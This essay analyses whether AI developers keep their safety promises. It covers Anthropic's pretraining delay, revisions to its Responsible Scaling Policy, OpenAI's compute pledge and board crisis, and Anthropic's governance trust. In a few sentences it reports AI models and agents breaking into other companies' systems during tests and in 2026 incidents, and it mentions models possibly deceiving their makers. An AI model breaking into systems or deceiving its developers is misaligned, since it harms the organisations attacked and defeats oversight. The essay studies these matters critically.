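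A voluntary pause is better evidence of a company's priorities than a pause after an incident, which may be damage control. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay was meant to hold the company to a "higher standard of safety". Anthropic said that no particular incident had prompted it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. But Anthropic's models had also broken into other companies' systems during tests that year, so Anthropic was probably under some pressure too.

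Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A six-week delay could use up nearly half of a three-month lead. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks would bring about as much improvement as 12 weeks did a year earlier.

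However, Anthropic continued small-scale research and development, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company did pause the general release of newer frontier models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Its shares were up 7% that morning and 15.9% by the close. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a group of global share indexes, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, though they clearly did not panic.

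Anthropic can reverse both measures on its own. It decides when its security is good enough for training to begin, and it can extend or end the delay in January. It can also drop the 14-day wait, which is only a trial. Even during the trial, research on safety and security is exempt, and the company decides which research qualifies.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. But it also cites better evidence for the delay than the essay. In the document it filed on 26 October before selling shares, Anthropic had already told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in such a document carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches believes that the company did postpone something. No comparable check exists for the 14-day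 wait, because Anthropic has not said that anyone will record which projects use a new model during it.

Evaluators working inside the company could close part of that gap if they could see the computing records. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says the evaluators have had less than the "employee-like" access the companies promised. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

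### Other explanations for restraint

The same acts could come from a wish for publicity, a fear of lawsuits or a shortage of computer chips. More than one of these explanations might be true, and the company might care about safety as well. To tell the explanations apart, an observer needs cases or records for which they predict different things.

A company that uses restraint as marketing should prefer acts that attract attention and sacrifice little. In April Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its skill at hacking. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland's DGI, describes how Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences. Amodei later wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably used up much of Anthropic's lead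 of several months. But a developer's claim that its model is too dangerous to sell is also a striking advertisement, and Tech Trenches argues that such warnings in 2026 kept coming around the time of product launches and fundraising.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic released models or took steps towards its share sale so often in the autumn of 2026 that almost any announcement, including a sincere warning, would have fallen near one. Restraint that a company did not advertise, and that outsiders learned of from a court case or a former employee, would be much harder to explain as marketing. The October filing is a modest example, because it described the delay to investors as a business risk a month before Amodei described it to the public as a safety measure.

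Publicity also distorts comparisons between companies. If Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral or a Chinese developer quietly abandoned a dangerous model, outsiders might never find out. So the shortage of such stories about them is only weak evidence that they would not abandon one.

OpenAI may plausibly have acted out of legal caution, since customers could sue if an agent used their accounts without permission. A company worried only about lawsuits would withhold the model from customers but keep using it for its own research, where a failure would be less likely to harm anyone who could sue. If it were worried about losing control of the model, it would restrict internal use too. Records of who used GPT-6.1 Astra after September, and under what safeguards, would help distinguish the two motives. So would the advice OpenAI's lawyers gave before the decision, though the company has good reasons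 to keep that private.

A developer that lacked the chips for a training run could delay it for six weeks, lose little by waiting, and call the delay a safety measure. No public evidence shows that Anthropic did this. An auditor could find out by checking how much computing capacity Anthropic had set aside for November and what happened to it. If the chips stood idle or went to safety research, Anthropic gave up training it could have done. If the chips had not arrived, or Anthropic needed them to serve customers, safety was probably not the main reason for the delay.

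### The temptation that has not yet come

A company's willingness to give up a modest sum for safety, even if sincere, is poor evidence of what it would do if an enormous sum were at stake. Suppose an observer wants to know the most that a developer would give up in any one decision to avoid a catastrophe, and thinks four answers are equally likely: $100 million, $1 billion, $100 billion, or whatever it takes. If the developer then gives up $200 million, the observer can rule out the first answer, and the chance that the developer would give up $500 billion rises from 25% to 33%. If it gives up another $200 million on nine later occasions, the chance is still 33%, because a developer with any of the three remaining limits would give up that much every time.

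The most important decision could require a developer to give up more than any of these companies has so far. A developer might have a model that can do most of its research, an ambiguous sign that the model is deceiving its makers, and a rival a few weeks behind. Stopping could mean losing the lead for good, and with it most of the company's value. Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading before settling at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. A $200 million contract is less than a five-thousandth of even the lower figure.

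A company that planned to race once the stakes were high would have good reason to behave well until then. A reputation for care helps it recruit researchers and win customers, and may persuade legislators to leave it alone. At low stakes it would therefore act much like a company that really put safety first, so its conduct would be weak evidence of its priorities.

A company's conduct can also change without a secret plan. Its leaders may sincerely expect to stop and then find reasons not to, or new leaders may see past caution differently. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model cautiously in 2019. Six years later, its former policy lead, Miles Brundage, accused the company of "rewriting history" about that launch (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He argued that a new company post leaned towards releasing models unless there was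 incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why the company would recognise that it had reached that point, or why it would then stop. The best available evidence would come from decisions that more closely resemble stopping, such as giving up a large lead while a rival was catching up and before any accident had forced the company to act. By Amodei's account, Anthropic came closest to this in the months when it held back Mythos, but it still expected to have a business afterwards.

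Bad conduct at low stakes is more informative than good conduct. If the developer in the example had refused to give up $200 million when safety plainly required it, only the lowest of the four answers would remain possible, and the chance that it would give up $500 billion would fall to zero. Real companies are less consistent, but breaking a promise when little is at stake is still strong reason to doubt that a company will keep its promises when the stakes are higher.

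## Have AI companies kept their safety promises?

A developer can let people down without breaking a promise, either by changing the promise first or by wording it so loosely that nothing would count as a breach. It helps to sort promises into six groups.

A company has *kept* a promise if it did what it said by the date it gave, and has *broken* it if it failed to do so while the promise was still in force. It has *openly changed* a promise if it announced the new wording and pointed out what it had dropped, and has *quietly changed* it if readers could find the difference only by comparing versions. A promise is *too vague to test* if the company never specified what would satisfy it. A promise was *never clearly made* if people expected something of the company that it never publicly committed to.

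| Company | Promise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strengthen safeguards for models that might help people make biological weapons | Kept in 2025, by its own account |
| Anthropic | Define its fourth safety level before training models at the third | Quietly changed |
| Anthropic | Pause if its safeguards fall behind its models | Openly changed in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Not push the frontier of AI capability | Never clearly made in public; accounts of private assurances conflict |
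| OpenAI | Devote 20% of its computing power to alignment | Too vague to settle, though probably broken in spirit |
| OpenAI | Not release models above a set level of risk | Openly changed in 2025 |
| Google | Report safety tests for major new models | Kept late for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| xAI | Publish a final safety framework by May 2025 | Broken; it published one in August |
| Meta | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Kept |
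| Mistral | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Broken |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | The White House and Seoul commitments | Never made |

As the last row illustrates, a company may have broken few promises only because it promised little. Anthropic has the most entries partly because it has published the most detailed promises.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights from theft and reporting publicly on safety. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

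The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only where a company's own documents showed that the answer was yes. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

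The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points, while the other eleven, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, not necessarily what they did. A zero means the researchers found no public proof, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reason to keep its defences against theft secret, so the 17% doesn't show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected. OpenAI may have earned its high score for things it would have done without the promise. Apple had had only five months to act when it was scored.

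Some of the promises were too vague to test without the researchers' help. For example, the companies promised to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which a company might satisfy by hiring one more employee. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them. They also want companies to report on their progress, perhaps after six months.

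The commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check in one respect, because they had a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta met the deadline, while Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu missed it. xAI published only a draft and said it would revise it within three months, but took six months to do so.

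*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of GovAI, reports that 12 companies had published such frameworks by March 2026. So at least eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not published one a year after the deadline, and more if some of the 12 had not signed.

The signatories also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. This is a commitment to pause, but each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them. A company can therefore meet the deadline by publishing a weak framework that commits it to almost nothing.

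### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It said that over four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem. Researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, so even a talented team can do little without it.

OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed the company had a lot more to do. Journalists reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it never came close to receiving 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

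Leike's account is strong evidence that the team did not get what it needed, because he led it and complained under his own name, but it does not quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI did not specify whether it meant a fifth of its computers at any one time or a total that it could use late in the four years. Nor did it define which research would count. The four years end only in July 2027, and the pledge covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date", as of 2023. If the company now had 50 times as much computing power (an invented figure), a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 0.4% of its current total.

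That argument would do little to satisfy someone who joined the team in 2023 because of the pledge. The natural reading of the pledge was that the team would have plenty of computing power while it worked, and its leader said it did not. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing how much computing power the team received.

### Late safety reports at Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. About three weeks later it published a six-page model card, Google's name for a short system card. It published a fuller technical report at the end of April, after the public had been using the model for a month.

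Google said this was an experimental release and that it would publish the documentation when it made the model generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model.

The White House commitment called for reports on significant new releases but set no deadline, so Google can say it kept its promise. However, a safety report is most useful before people start using a model, when they can still decide not to. Calling a model "experimental" makes little difference to the risk if anyone can use it. If a company may delay its report by using that label, it can decide for itself when the promise applies.

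xAI waited longer. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who later answered Coxon's resignation letter, called the release without documentation "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results at the time.

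Unlike Google, xAI had not signed the White House commitments. At Seoul it had promised to be open about how it was applying its framework, with exceptions for security and sensitive commercial information, but that did not clearly require a system card on the day of release. Publishing the card late was therefore bad practice, but only arguably a broken promise. xAI much more clearly broke a promise when it missed the May deadline it had set itself for its framework.

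### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Some of Anthropic's early supporters, including the Facebook co-founder and Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz, believed that it would not release models more capable than anyone else's. The writer Gwern Branwen has said he came away from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 believing that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only "second-best" ones.

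At first Anthropic behaved that way, holding back the original Claude. Then in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and said the model outperformed its peers on most common tests.

Some Anthropic employees have since said that holding back was never an explicit commitment, only what the company was generally trying to do at the time. Publicly, the company had said little more than that it aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", which did not rule out releasing the model.

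According to the employees, this was a habit without a commitment, like the surplus lunches in Hawley's example. But two people who spoke to Amodei got similar impressions, which makes it less likely that either of them imagined the assurance. He might have described a plan that they heard as a promise, or made a promise and later changed his mind. Notes or emails from 2022 could help show which happened. If Amodei knew that an investor had mistaken a plan for a promise, he had a duty to correct the misunderstanding.

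The most detailed published case against any one AI company, a long essay concluding that Anthropic is untrustworthy, relies partly on this dispute. It was written before Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026. The author adds that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX who also invested early in Anthropic, had the same impression as Moskovitz, and that Anthropic's leaders gave similar assurances to prospective employees. The claim about Singh was new, and the author generally doesn't name the sources of new claims, in order to protect them. These additions deserve less weight than Moskovitz's and Branwen's own accounts.

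### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic's promise to pause is easier to examine because every version is in writing. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. More capable models needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause if it could train a model but could not yet meet the safeguards for that model's level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

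| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | When it could loosen its limits |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its ability to train models outran its safeguards | In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Whenever it lacked safeguards to keep catastrophic risk acceptable | If a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
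| February 2026 | When it was clearly in the lead, or had yet to match rivals who all had strong safeguards | Once it no longer believed that it had a significant lead |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection, but Williams and Freund found the wider exception in a footnote. They argue that this exception made the whole commitment conditional in principle, and that Anthropic failed to correct the many people who thought it was binding.

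Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two lists of precautions: those the company plans to take whatever its rivals do, and those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally". That list now includes protecting model weights from theft by foreign governments, a safeguard Anthropic had expected its most advanced models to need. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

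Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that could automate most AI research, it cannot yet make a strong argument that the model is safe, and a less careful rival is a month behind. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic should pause. Under the 2026 policy, neither condition for delay applies, because Anthropic has no significant lead and its rivals do not all have strong safeguards. It would still have to publish a risk assessment and keep its existing protections, but it could go ahead. A close race with a careless rival is also the situation that worries Anthropic most, so the 2026 policy does not commit it to delay in the case where an outsider would most want it to.

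Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its 2023 policy that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". In 2026, however, the company argued that the risk from the whole industry is what matters, and that stopping while others continued could increase that risk.

### Smaller changes to the same policy

The essay against Anthropic makes three charges about earlier revisions. Anthropic's own documents support two of them and part of the third.

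In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause" if one proved necessary. According to the essay, the company later removed this promise without announcing it. The promise is not among the governance commitments in the 2026 policy, and Anthropic's published summary of the 2024 changes mentions changes to its procedural commitments but not to this promise. Losing the promise matters because a company that has planned to survive a pause will find it much easier to choose one.

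The second charge is that Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before training models that needed ASL-3. The essay dates the removal to October 2024. Anthropic's list of changes for that month omits it, and the company acknowledged it only in March 2025, in a changelog at the back of the policy. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels, so it would review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That is a reasonable argument for changing the promise, but people who had relied on the promise needed to hear it when Anthropic made the change.

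The third charge concerns employees who might steal a model. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic announced the change, but made it just as the old standard was about to apply. Its stated reason was that people seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to steal the model.

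The author also reports that people familiar with the leaders' thinking believe the policy's commitments have no bearing on the leaders' decisions. If true, this would be more damaging than any of the three charges, but it depends on unnamed sources, and nothing in the published versions can confirm or refute it.

According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic also reported in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. On the same day, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Anthropic could be candid about this small breach only because its original promise had set a numerical deadline.

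### Why the companies say they changed their minds

Anthropic begins its defence of the 2026 rewrite by claiming that the first policy wrongly assumed tests would show clearly when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests do not show that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

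Some of the safeguards may also have been impossible. The post cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strictest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

These are good reasons for a new policy, but not all of them justify a weaker one. If a company cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, it could treat the uncertainty as a reason to wait. Anthropic did something like this in 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It expects precaution to be too burdensome at higher safety levels.

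Anthropic's post argues that if Anthropic paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Suppose that Anthropic's work adds two points of catastrophic risk and a rival's adds four (the numbers are invented). If Anthropic pauses and the rival hires its researchers, wins its customers and becomes a five-point risk, the total still falls from six to five. The pause increases total risk only if it raises the rival's risk above six. Anthropic's post contains no estimate of this kind, so readers cannot tell how strong the argument is.

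Other developers can use the same argument. If each leading company believes that the others are less careful, each will conclude that it should not pause alone, and none will pause. Williams and Freund accept that this collective problem is real and conclude that Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds every developer. They also warn that other developers may cite Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

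In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for a published safety index judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause. The judgment about Google DeepMind and Meta is second-hand, and readers would need to compare those companies' old and new frameworks to confirm it.

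The last part of the defence is that a flexible plan may make a company more honest. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive to decide that the model hadn't crossed it. The new policy requires regular Risk Reports on the overall danger from the company's models, including some used only internally. A bad report does not automatically stop a release, so its writers have less reason to understate the danger. Holden Karnofsky, who warned listeners against relying on ironclad promises, led the work on the new policy.

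Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused, and that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one for show. But removing the consequences of crossing the threshold is an odd way to reduce the temptation to misreport, when Anthropic could instead have let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed it. The new policy does require outside review of some Risk Reports, but an unfavourable review does not block a release.

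### Was the change announced, explained and convenient?

Anthropic announced the rewrite on 24 February 2026, the day it took effect, and explained its reasons at length. It handled this change better than the smaller ones of 2024. But it did not explain its reasons beforehand, so people who had joined or supported the company because of the pause commitment had no public chance to object before the company dropped it.

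The promise had also begun to look harder to keep. On 10 February, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. It changed the commitment before it had to pause, but when it could already see that the commitment would become harder to meet.

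The timing alone doesn't prove bad faith. A company that sincerely made an unworkable promise would probably discover the problem around the time it had to prepare to keep it, which is also when a company that never intended to keep its promise would change it. In the same week, Anthropic also refused the US defence department's terms at some risk to its business, so its leaders were not simply dropping every limit that had become costly.

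The direction of the changes is more revealing. Anthropic has made some of its rules stricter. In 2024 it added a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to ask for outside review of Risk Reports. The essay therefore overstates the pattern when it argues that the leaders' changes of mind consistently suited the company, and that they would sometimes have become stricter if they were only learning from experience. But most of the tightening has been in what Anthropic must study and disclose, while the limits on when it may train or release a model have become looser. Learning could explain some of that loosening too, since a company that knew little in 2023 might well have set its limits too strictly.

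Companies' later conduct can show whether they follow flexible plans more faithfully than fixed ones. By April 2026, Anthropic said it had met two goals in its new safety roadmap, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security. It also revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to make clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. The version dated 8 July 2026 was the fifth in less than five months.

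Anthropic then used that freedom to pause some training in the summer and delay its next model in November. OpenAI also halted some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. These pauses show that a company may stop without having promised to. But the summer pauses came after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who welcomed the pauses but asked the companies to act "proactively" next time, before they lost control of anything.

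## Who inside a company can stop a dangerous decision?

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 because their managers decided to. If the managers had wanted to carry on, only somebody with the power to overrule them, such as a board of directors, could have forced a pause. To judge how much such a power is worth, it helps to ask who may halt a training run or a release, who can remove that person, what information reaches them, and whether anyone has ever used the power when doing so would cost the company money.

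A committee may have a formal veto, but its members will hesitate to use it if the chief executive can dismiss them. A board that learns about a model from the news can't stop its release. If nobody has ever used their power to stop a decision, outsiders can't tell whether no dangerous decision has come up or people were afraid to oppose one.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a business that could take investors' money. The non-profit's board kept control of that business, and the board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity rather than to the investors. By November 2023 the board had six members, including Sam Altman, the chief executive.

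On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as the board's chair, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest about $13 billion in OpenAI, offered jobs to both men and to any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed it. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

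OpenAI's directors still had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to its technology, so the same researchers could have kept building similar models at Microsoft, where the non-profit's board had no authority. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of a company with hardly any staff and lost their influence over the technology.

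Besides any loyalty they felt, many of the people who signed the letter had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale looked likely to collapse without him.

The directors also explained very little, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation nobody would back up with examples. A board that stopped a particular release and published the test results behind its decision might keep more of its staff. No leading AI developer's board has publicly tried this.

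### What came out later

Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In one example later reported by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

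Sutskever gave his account under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the problem disappear. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He admitted he had relied on second-hand knowledge without checking it with some of the people involved.

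The deposition is one witness's account, not a court's finding, but it supports the directors' claim that they had serious reasons to doubt Altman's candour. It also shows that they were badly placed to investigate him, because they depended on a few executives who would speak to them in secret.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the summary, the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's complaint about safety processes is hard to reconcile with that finding, and outsiders can't properly compare the two because OpenAI did not publish the full report.

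The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model, because the directors were trying to remove a person they did not believe, not block a particular release. But a board that tried to halt a profitable model over the chief executive's objections could meet the same resistance from staff, investors and partners.

### OpenAI after its restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have tried to block the change. They agreed not to, in return for several conditions:

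- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
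- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board.

The last condition addresses a weakness in the foundation's oversight. When the restructuring took effect, all the foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they were in effect supervising themselves.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, day-to-day decisions start below the board. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the tests of a model and its safeguards, then recommends what to do. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he appoints, makes the decision and can reject the recommendation. Only the committee or the board can overrule that decision.

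On paper this is a stronger check than the one that failed in 2023, because state officials could go to court if OpenAI ignored the conditions. But the committee still depends on the company's staff to tell it what the tests found, and it is unclear whether it has ever used its power against management. Saachi Jain described the model's failings when she explained why OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so we can't tell from her explanation whether Altman had wanted to release it. If the committee had stopped a model against his wishes, that would be much better evidence that the check works.

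### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has the power to choose most of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes how the trust fits into a structure with five classes of shares.

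| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company they own | Casts 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors |
| A | The public and other investors | Casts the remaining 49.9% |
| N | Mainly business partners | Has almost no votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few special matters |

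The trust cannot itself halt a training run, and it has no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors to block its release. If the directors refused, the trustees could remove the four they had elected and choose others who would vote to block the release or replace Amodei, but the model could be released before they finished.

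It also works only if the trust fills its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the board on 7 October, before the share sale. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the rules let Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have won a vote on releasing a model against all three of the trust's directors if the other two shareholder-chosen directors sided with him. He should not have been able to break a tie on a vote to dismiss him, because he would have had a conflict of interest.

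By then the trust had chosen three directors: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has relevant experience, because Novartis has to prove to regulators that its drugs are safe before selling them, but none of the three is an AI safety researcher.

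The trust's original members included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who left in 2024 to work for the US government. Its chair is now Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The distinction matters most when test results are ambiguous, because trustees who can't assess the evidence themselves would have to rely on outside experts or on the managers they are meant to check.

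According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that the trust's directors have time to object. The trust can also ask for outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports. It has already elected directors, but there is no public record of it removing one, or of its directors blocking a release that management wanted.

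### Who can overrule the trust

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, which protects them from a chief executive who wants to replace them with friendlier trustees. But when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe but did not publish how large the majority had to be.

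On 7 October 2026, neither the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust nor a separate voting agreement was public. loops found no provision in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation letting shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such provision must be in the trust agreement. The voting agreement might have required the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. loops called on Anthropic to publish both documents, and thought the company might do so as part of the share sale.

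Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them, even though the trust is supposed to check how the founders manage the company. The employees vote through their Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely according to how many shares each employee has pledged to charity. This may give more votes to people who care about the mission. But the employees also work for the founders and may side with them, as most of OpenAI's staff did with their chief executive in 2023.

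Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the founders' special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so no single founder has the control that Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the founders' and employees' special shares, ending the founders' control, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Mowshowitz thinks the trust would then run the company. He expects this to happen well after Anthropic anticipates the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world. If the company is right about the timing, the founders will still be in control when the most important decisions are made.

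The trust's secrecy makes it hard to judge, even when its formal powers are clear. It does not have to make its own public filings. If the trustees had privately threatened to remove a director, or had decided not to after a warning from staff, outsiders would probably never know.

### What Anthropic owes its investors

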